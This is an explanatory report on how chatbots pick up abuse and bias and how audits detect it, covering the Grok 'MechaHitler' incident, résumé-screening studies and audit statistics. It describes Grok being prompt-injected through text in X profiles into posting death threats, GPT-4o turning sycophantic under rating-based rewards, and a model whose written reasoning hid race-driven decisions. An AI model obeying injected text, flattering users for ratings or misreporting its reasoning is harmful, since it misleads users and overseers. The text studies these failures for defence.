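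The researchers then tried several ways of training a smaller version of the bot on this material. Teaching it to imitate all the users' messages lowered its score on an automatic measure of quality from 82.9 to 79.0 per cent. Labelling the bot's own past replies as good or bad, then training it to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones, raised the score to 94.5 per cent after two rounds. The labels came from the same model that did the scoring, so this measure is partly circular. But human evaluators also rated 94.4 per cent of replies from the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Training on conversations with the public can therefore improve a chatbot, provided that the developer doesn't treat everything users type as an example to follow.

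### Copying within a conversation

Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, usually with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), and the model continues this text. In its training data, insults tend to follow insults, so a hostile message makes a hostile reply more likely.

Chatbots can pick up abuse from their users without being retrained, as BlenderBot 3 did. Its replies were inappropriate 0.6 per cent of the time in ordinary conversations and 2.4 per cent in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the unsafe replies came after the user had goaded or abused the chatbot.

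Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public threads on X, formerly Twitter, where several people can write and strangers can read the result. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. An automatic detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, most often for obscenity. The researchers read the flagged replies and found two main triggers. Some users had asked Grok to adopt a persona, for example by requesting a translation in the style of Snoop Dogg with added swearing. Others had sworn at Grok, and it had replied in similar language. One profanity-filled reply accurately explained why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water.

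The detector flagged no attacks on identity groups, although the study period includes the day in July when Grok praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they collected the data. They also sampled only about 150 conversations for every six hours in July, or roughly 400 for the 16 hours of that incident. The 0.09 per cent figure is therefore a fair guide to everyday rudeness on the site, but it is unreliable for rare, serious failures.

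### Grok in July 2025 and the developer's instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed lines one at a time, tested the results, and identified three that affected Grok's behavior. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

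According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Grok was copying from the conversation, but a developer's instruction had made this copying much stronger. Extremists were presumably already posting on X on 6 July, and by xAI's account the instructions changed overnight, so the company bears more of the responsibility than the phrase "manipulated by users" suggests. On 9 July, Musk similarly wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

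xAI's account leaves some things unexplained. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which is hard to put down to echoing alone. A few days later Musk gave another reason, complaining of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. That would place part of the fault in the original training data. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to be offensive can only bring out what a model is able to produce.

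xAI had also deliberately added an instruction to Grok's newest prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder describes *New York Times* tests which found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. The apology did not list this instruction among the causes. The Decoder reports that xAI nevertheless removed it from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but left a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt. It is unknown how much the instruction contributed to the posts.

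xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Its account does not suggest that Grok had trained on users' posts during those 16 hours.

### Reading live posts and web pages

A chatbot with a search tool turns the user's question into a query, retrieves pages or posts, and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who publishes something the search finds can therefore affect the answer, much as bloggers once changed Google's results for "Jew".

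Grok 4, released days after the incident, produced a small feedback loop without retraining. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked for Grok's surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. News about the earlier model's output had become a source for the new model's answer. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases.

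The fix covered only one kind of question. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users got Grok to post offensive messages by exploiting the text of their own X profiles. According to InternetUA (2026), Grok repeated false accusations against Musk and a call to kill him. Grok's own explanation was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. This fits the reports, though a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. The target was one man rather than a protected group, but the same trick could presumably work with a racist message.

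### Training on users' ratings

Users can change a chatbot's model by rating its replies, even if they never type anything offensive. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer can use the ratings as part of a reward, a score for each reply. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

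OpenAI described a failure of this kind, though involving flattery rather than discrimination, after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model too agreeable, so that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

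Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 50 per cent of users approve of the frank answer and 90 per cent approve of the flattering one. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If ratings make up half, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings make up more than a third of the total.

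OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. The model did well in evaluations, and early users liked it, as one would expect when a model flatters them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. The new reward is documented, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

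The same process could favour discriminatory replies, because a small group has little effect on an average rating. Suppose a joke mocks a group that makes up 5 per cent of raters. If everyone in that group dislikes the joke and 90 per cent of the other raters like it, its overall approval is 85.5 per cent, higher than that of a harmless joke that 80 per cent of all raters like. OpenAI did not report such an effect.

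### Regulators' responses

In September 2025 the European Commission sent X questions that covered Grok's antisemitic posts from July, according to IT-Online. Its main case is a formal investigation of Grok that it opened on 26 January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the inquiry will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

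The case was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and argues that the law required them to. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation into Grok's insulting replies.

In October 2026 the British regulator Ofcom warned X that it was still concerned about the removal of illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The warning was about moderation of the platform, but it is also relevant to Grok, which can read hateful posts that stay up.

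### Which defences close which route

| Defence | Training on messages | Copying in a conversation | Live reading | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Closed until the next version | Open | Open | Closed until the next version |
| Removing bad training data | Narrower | Open | Open | Narrower |
| Filtering replies | Catches some abuse | Catches some abuse | Catches some abuse | Catches some abuse |
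| Limiting live sources | Open | Open | Narrower, or closed if search is off | Open |

Freezing the weights means not training on anything users do while a version is in service. If xAI's account is right, this would not have stopped Grok's posts in July 2025. The other defences in the table would not correct a bad instruction from the developer either, though a filter might catch some of the results. A developer has to test changes to instructions as carefully as changes to the model.

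Removing bad data works best when the developer judges users as well as individual messages. Shuster and colleagues describe a benchmark in which half the users are trolls who supply toxic messages or false labels. Ordinary training on this data raised the error rate from 4 to 31 per cent. Judging each example separately cut it to 19 per cent at best, and also considering each user's record cut it to 12 per cent.

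Instructing a model not to search, as xAI did, limits its use of live sources less reliably than blocking the search in software, because the model may not follow the instruction. Turning search off altogether would cut off those sources but leave the chatbot unable to discuss the day's news.

### Filters that silence the people they should protect

BlenderBot 3 checked both the user's message and its own reply with a safety classifier and a list of keywords, and changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Harmless messages are so much more common than abuse that even a filter with a low error rate blocks many of them. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are abusive, and a filter blocks 90 of those but also 2 per cent of the rest. Of the 288 messages it blocks, 198 are harmless, which is more than two-thirds.

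These mistakes affect some groups more than others. Words such as "Jewish" or "lesbian" are common in abuse, so a filter trained on examples of abuse can treat the words themselves as a sign of it. People who use these words to describe their own lives then trigger the filter more often than others do. If a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague called her a slur, it may change the subject. Dialect can have a similar effect. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English.

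Filters also catch people who are arguing against abuse. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports that posts criticising antisemitic statements, and neutral news reports about them, were a frequent source of false alarms. Telling the language model who had published a post reduced these errors. Kristina Gligoric and colleagues (2024), cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026), attribute the censoring of replies that criticise abuse to systems that can't distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. They report that teaching the distinction helps.

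Methods for excluding trolls carry a related risk. One method discards ratings from any user who often disagrees with a model trained on everybody's ratings. This could also exclude a Jewish user who objects to remarks that most people let pass. Even complaints that look sincere divide opinion. Xu and colleagues found that reviewers judged as good 46 per cent of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. When reviewers and users disagree, the developer needs to know who the reviewers are before assuming that they are right.

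Developers can reduce over-blocking without giving up much safety. When Xu and colleagues trained the small BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages with one stock refusal, it gave safe replies at least 99 per cent of the time, but its quality score fell from 90.4 to 39.7 per cent. They then varied the refusals and added harmless conversations as examples of when not to refuse. The quality score returned to 90.4 per cent, and in the most hostile test 99.6 per cent of replies were still safe.

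## Chatbots that respond to names and dialect

A chatbot's language model, like its filters, can treat people differently because of how they write. It can change its answer in response to a name, a dialect or a stored fact, even if nobody mentions race or sex. The person affected may be the user or somebody the user asks about, such as a job applicant.

### How a name gets into an answer

Like other proxies, a name can change a model's answer even if the model never infers the person's race or sex. If a first name appears more often near "nurse" than near "engineer" in the training data, adding that name to a question about careers makes "nurse" a little more likely in the answer.

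Models also represent race and sex more generally, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for texts that signalled Black people and texts that signalled white people. The difference between the two averages gave a direction along which the activations vary with race. If the first set of texts averages 4 along this direction and the second averages 2, setting every text's value to 3 should keep most of the difference from affecting the rest of the computation.

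When they did this to models screening job applicants, racial gaps shrank. The gaps also shrank for anonymised résumés whose only clue to race was an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The researchers had found the direction using texts unrelated to these colleges, so the models had very probably linked the colleges with race.

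A chatbot can get a name from a résumé that a user pastes in. ChatGPT can also store a name in its memory for later chats, or read one from a profile the user has written. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time. Dialect and spelling appear in the messages themselves, so they don't need to be stored.

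### Judgements based on dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Many came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Without ever mentioning race, the researchers put each tweet into a sentence like "A person who says this tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" and other adjectives.

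The models associated speakers of African American English less with jobs in general, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7 per cent of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 22.8 per cent if it was in standard English. These figures are evidence of an association in the models, but they are not a forecast of what legal software would do, because a real court would not decide a case on a tweet alone.

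The models gave very different answers when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly. GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", while those for speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud".

Training on human feedback seems to have reduced only open prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained on people's ratings of its replies. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. This compares only two models, which may differ in other ways. But larger models showed a similar split, with less open prejudice and more covert prejudice.

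### Newer models

Newer models show the same split as those Hofmann and colleagues tested. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) covers 19 models tested in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to rate a writer as hireable when a short self-introduction was in African American English, by about 30 percentage points on average. But when Törnberg changed only the name in a biography, all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average.

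Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the answers, but a penalty for dialect is harder to notice. His explanation fits the results, although he had no access to the companies' training. The size of the dialect gap is less certain, because it comes from 15 introductions that he wrote to contain many features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found that more such features produce stronger stereotypes, so models might penalise a text much less if it has only one or two.

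Some of the answers could also have an innocent explanation. The largest gap, 77 points, was for whether the text had a professional tone, and a model might answer "no" because it has learned what employers expect. That doesn't explain why 16 of the 19 models gave lower ratings for intelligence.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models rated matched tweets for traits such as politeness and laziness. The gaps between dialects were wider when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each alone. This matters for hiring, where software often ranks applicants against one another. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps further. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they asked models openly about African Americans in general, while Kondapally's team labeled individual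 tweets. A model could describe the group favorably and still rate a labeled tweet lower.

Kondapally and colleagues then retrained models to give both versions the same scores. This narrowed the gaps for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably narrow them in side-by-side comparisons.

Part of the cause may be a shortage of training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which rate replies during training, often give mainstream English higher scores. Other dialects are affected too. Kondapally and colleagues describe a study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which native speakers of ten English dialects wrote informal prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some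 dialects got worse replies because the models understood them less well.

### OpenAI's test on real chats

Most tests of language models use prompts written by researchers, but Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT users. They had six OpenAI models answer these messages as if the user had a different name. One message read "What is 44:4". An early version of GPT-4o mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants when the name was "Melissa", and as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was "Anthony". The finished version answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11 for both names.

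A single pair of answers proves little because chatbots also vary their replies at random. The researchers allowed for this by subtracting the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could refer to early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering in 25 per cent of pairs. The reverse happens in another 25 per cent, so the net rate is zero.

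For random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent in every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 exceeded 2 per cent and the others stayed below 1 per cent. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by sex or race. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent can affect many chats because ChatGPT has so many users. Out of 100 million chats, 15 million might include a name, and in up to 15,000 of those a man and a woman would get stereotypically different answers.

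There were too many replies for people to read, so another model, GPT-4o, judged them. At first the researchers told it which reply had gone to the woman, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even when they swapped the labels. They then hid the labels and asked it which reply would stereotypically go to whom. On a sample of public chats, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The gender results are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the low rates of harmful stereotypes it found for race are much less so. Models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better.

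The study also found that biases were 3 to 12 times smaller in finished models than in the same models before reinforcement learning. Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name and kept the user's wording, so their method cannot detect a penalty for dialect, as they acknowledge. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Hofmann's finding about human feedback. The study also covers only English, two sexes, four racial groups and the first message of each chat.

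### Who gets the interview

Studies differ on which groups language models favour when screening résumés. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. They added names to more than 500 résumés and looked at the top 10 per cent for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent, and Black men's names never did better than white men's.

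These percentages measure how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was, and they depend on which names were used. The white names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the difference in population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. This makes the main result weak evidence of bias against Black names as such, but real Black applicants could still be disadvantaged because their names are more likely to be rare in the training data.

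Studies of chatbots have more often found a preference for women and non-white candidates. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured both groups. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

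In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) asked models to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications for real job adverts. The most balanced model chose the woman only 41 per cent of the time.

One explanation is that models have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same test to 14 models, the newest from April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on offering an interview. A second test compared men and women. The table shows five of the models.

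| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points in favour of Black names (weak evidence) | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

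GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white or male names. Gao and colleagues think that companies' training against bias first overshot and has since become more accurate. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that such training played a role. But one model is weak evidence about all the models of 2023, and differences between companies could explain much of the later variation.

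The age of the models can't explain all the conflicting findings either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive bias by sex and race. The other found neither, but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation.

The way a test is set up can affect its results as much as the model does. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models' choices between candidates also depended on the order in which the prompt listed them. If a researcher always lists the man first, a model that favors the first candidate will appear to favor men.

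The size of the gap also depends on how many decisions are close. Suppose a name adds one point to an applicant's score. If the pass mark is 50 and one applicant in 100 would otherwise score 49, the name changes one decision. If the pass mark is 80 and 12 in 100 would otherwise score 79, it changes 12. The model's bias is the same in both cases, but the measured gap is 1 percentage point in the first and 12 in the second.

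### Who gets the higher salary

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the user asks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models suggested paying women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men.

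Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary. Every model's estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or roughly 600 to 1,700 dollars a year on a salary of 60,000 dollars.

Those versions differed in wording as well as in the applicant's sex. The men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with the same wording for both. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt gave the model the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when the role was a senior expert. Where these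 cues had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

The preference for hiring women and the lower salaries suggested for them may have a common explanation. Developers have good reason to train models not to reject people because of their sex. A question about salary looks more like a request for a fact about the labour market, where women earn less on average, so a model may predict a lower figure for a woman. A woman who asks a chatbot how much to request could then ask for less and be paid less, which would help keep its prediction accurate.

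### When adapting to a user helps

Some differences between answers are appropriate. If a user has told the chatbot that she is pregnant, its advice about medicines should take that into account. Eloundou and colleagues see no problem with using a stored name to greet someone or fill in a form. They also acknowledge a case for tailoring some answers to a user's likely background, since this could make the average answer more useful. But a name is an unreliable guide to a person's background. In their tests, a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone because of their Asian-sounding name.

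The "ECE" question shows how such guesses can harm some users. Suppose 80 per cent of the women who ask it mean education and 80 per cent of the men mean engineering. A chatbot that guesses from the user's name would be right four times out of five. Without the name, it would be right only half the time if equal numbers of men and women asked. But the chatbot that uses names would give female engineers and male teachers the wrong answer every time they asked. It could avoid this by covering both meanings or asking which one the user wants.

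A guess is easier to defend when the user can see it and correct it. Someone who gets projects for the wrong subject will notice at once, but someone who gets a lower salary estimate or a simpler explanation probably won't, because they never see the answer another person would have got. For medical questions, where sex can matter a great deal, a chatbot can ask the user's sex instead of guessing it from a name.

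To limit the use of personal details, OpenAI tells the model that a user-written profile is irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests and should be mentioned only when a request is directly related to it. This may stop a chatbot from bringing up a user's name for no reason, but the name can still influence the response even when the model follows the instruction. Eloundou and colleagues found some bias with these instructions in place, and the rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory than when it came from a profile.

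### From test prompts to products

Gao and colleagues' clean result for GPT-5.4-mini came from a very simple prompt that gave the employer's name, job title, location and date but no job description. Karvonen and Marks showed why the same model may behave differently in a recruiting product. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models they tested had almost no bias. When the researchers added material from Meta's careers page and kept the warnings, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the page's statements about diversity made little difference.

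Asking the models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect it. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

More context can also reduce bias. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, the models treated men's and women's names differently in 85.2 per cent of tests when the résumé contained only a name and a job title, but in 63 per cent when it was complete. Eloundou and colleagues found that even a small change in wording, asking for "some" ECE projects instead of "5", removed the difference between the responses to two names. A test on a bare prompt can therefore overstate or understate the bias in a product, and there is no reliable way to tell which.

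None of these résumé experiments tested a commercial product on its real applicants or measured how recruiters used the scores. Employers can hide names, which the Manhattan Institute found helpful, but the résumé still shows colleges and other clues to who the applicant is. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased by stated sex and race than earlier ones, but still substantially biased by applicants' education.

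Changing the activations directly, as Karvonen and Marks did, kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points even with realistic prompts. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have. Such an employer can still test the exact prompt it uses, and needs to retest whenever the prompt or the model changes.

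## How audits detect proxies and feedback loops

An *audit* is a systematic test of a running system for unequal treatment or results. An employer can do a simple one by rerunning its hiring prompt with different names on the résumés. The auditor's access mostly determines what an audit can find. An outsider can send inputs and record the answers, users can share what a service showed them, and a company can search its own records. An engineer with the model can change one input at a time and see how the score changes.

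### Testing from outside

A *paired test* needs the least access. The auditor sends two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the answers. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, the US housing department pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters were treated. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman later sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships. The testers followed the same script, wore similar clothes and drove similar rented cars. Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men.

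An auditor can use software to test thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. She should use many names, so that one odd name can't decide the result, and vary which résumé comes first. Since nothing else differs, the name must have caused any consistent gap in the answers. But the system may have reacted to something about the name other than race. When Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers still argue about whether some employers were reacting to unfamiliar names or to the social class the names suggested. Paired tests also miss most proxies. Both résumés in a pair have the same address and college, so a system that marks down applicants from mostly Black postcodes treats them alike and passes.

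Auditors can use automated fake accounts to test services that respond to behaviour. They create accounts that are identical except for one randomly assigned trait, have them do the same things at the same time, and record what each one sees. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky used fake guest accounts to contact the hosts of 6,400 Airbnb listings. Hosts accepted 50 per cent of inquiries from accounts with white-sounding names and 42 per cent from accounts with Black-sounding names. This discrimination came from the hosts, not from Airbnb's software. The gap was much smaller among hosts who already had a review from a Black guest, a pattern that a quirk of the experiment would not easily explain.

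An auditor who doesn't know whether a difference will show up in prices, ads or something else can record everything the service shows and train a classifier to tell the groups apart, as Datta and colleagues did with Google's ads. If the classifier is clearly more accurate on new pages than it is when she shuffles the group labels, the service treated the groups differently. This test doesn't measure how large the difference was, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the service treated the groups the same.

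Platforms often block fake accounts. Airbnb's bot detection limited Edelman's team to five cities, and an audit of Uber needed a separate credit card for every account. A platform could also quietly treat suspected bots differently, and the audit would then measure how it treats bots rather than real users. New accounts have no history, so audits that use them can't measure how years of personalisation have affected real users.

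### Data from users and companies

Real users can donate that history, usually by installing a browser extension that records what a service shows them. Ronald Robertson and colleagues recruited people with different political views. On each person's computer, they collected Google results for the same search in a normal window and a private one. The personalised results from the normal window were no more partisan than those from the private one.

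Donated data includes the proxies in people's real behaviour, which fake accounts mostly lack. But people who agree to install an extension are not a random sample, and their own choices affect what they see. If women in the sample see fewer engineering jobs than men, the auditor has to find out whether they also searched for them less often.

Company records cover everyone, including the people a system turned down. The auditor links each decision to the person's group and compares selection and error rates. The auditor then compares people from different groups who got equal scores, using evidence that didn't go into the target, as Obermeyer's team did in hospitals. In an internal audit of Bing, Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues treated rewording a search as a sign of dissatisfaction. They found no difference between men and women and mild differences by age. The main weaknesses are that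 records often leave out race, that they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants, and that the company decides who may see them.

An auditor with access to the model can test it on any input. In one study, researchers tested a widely used language-identification program on tweets. The program classified 13.2 per cent of tweets in African American English as not English, compared with 7.6 per cent of tweets in English more typical of white users. An auditor with this access still needs company records to learn who applies for a job and what a recruiter does with the score.

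### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the four-fifths ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 that US agencies use as a rule of thumb. The gap could still be luck. To check, the auditor works out how large a gap chance would usually produce if the tool passed men and women at the same underlying rate. Her best estimate of that rate is 100 in 400, or 25 per cent. The standard error of the gap, roughly its typical size under chance alone, is then

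√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The actual gap of 10 points is 2.3 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 2 per cent of the time. Auditors usually call a result statistically significant when that figure, the *p*-value, is below 5 per cent.

| Applicants in each group | Men passed | Women passed | Four-fifths ratio | Gap ÷ standard error | *p*-value |
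|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 200 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 29.5% | 0.98 | 2.4 | 1% |

With 20 applicants in each group, the same 10-point gap would be inconclusive, because the data would fit anything from a 37-point advantage for men to a 17-point advantage for women. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the auditor needs about 290 applicants from each group. With 100,000 in each group, even a half-point gap is statistically significant, though few people would call it serious. A significant result means that luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but it doesn't show why the rates differ.

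The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), allow exceptions. A difference too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers of people. The ratio can also hide a gap in failure rates. If a tool passes 98 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.98, but women fail twice as often.

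Paired tests need a different calculation because the two answers in a pair are not independent. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of résumés the model gives both versions the same answer 960 times, favours the white name 28 times and favours the Black name 12 times. If the name made no difference, each of the 40 split pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 2 per cent of the time. If about half of all the résumés pass, the formula for separate groups would give a *p*-value of nearly 50 per cent, and the audit would miss the effect.

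The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination law, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The disparate impact statute would stay in force, so applicants could still sue over unequal selection rates. A separate proposal would end employers' duty to keep records that allow analysis by race and sex. That would probably harm audits more, because auditors can compare selection rates without the guidelines but need the records to do so.

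### Estimating race from a name and an address

Some companies may not record race. US lenders generally can't ask applicants about it unless the loan is a mortgage, so auditors estimate it. The most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and address. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US lending regulator, published an assessment of its use of BISG in 2014. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, recount that regulators relied on estimated race in a series of car loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics doubted that such estimates could support cases with large penalties.

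For each racial group, the method multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to the group by the share of the whole group that lives in the area. It then divides each result by the total for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

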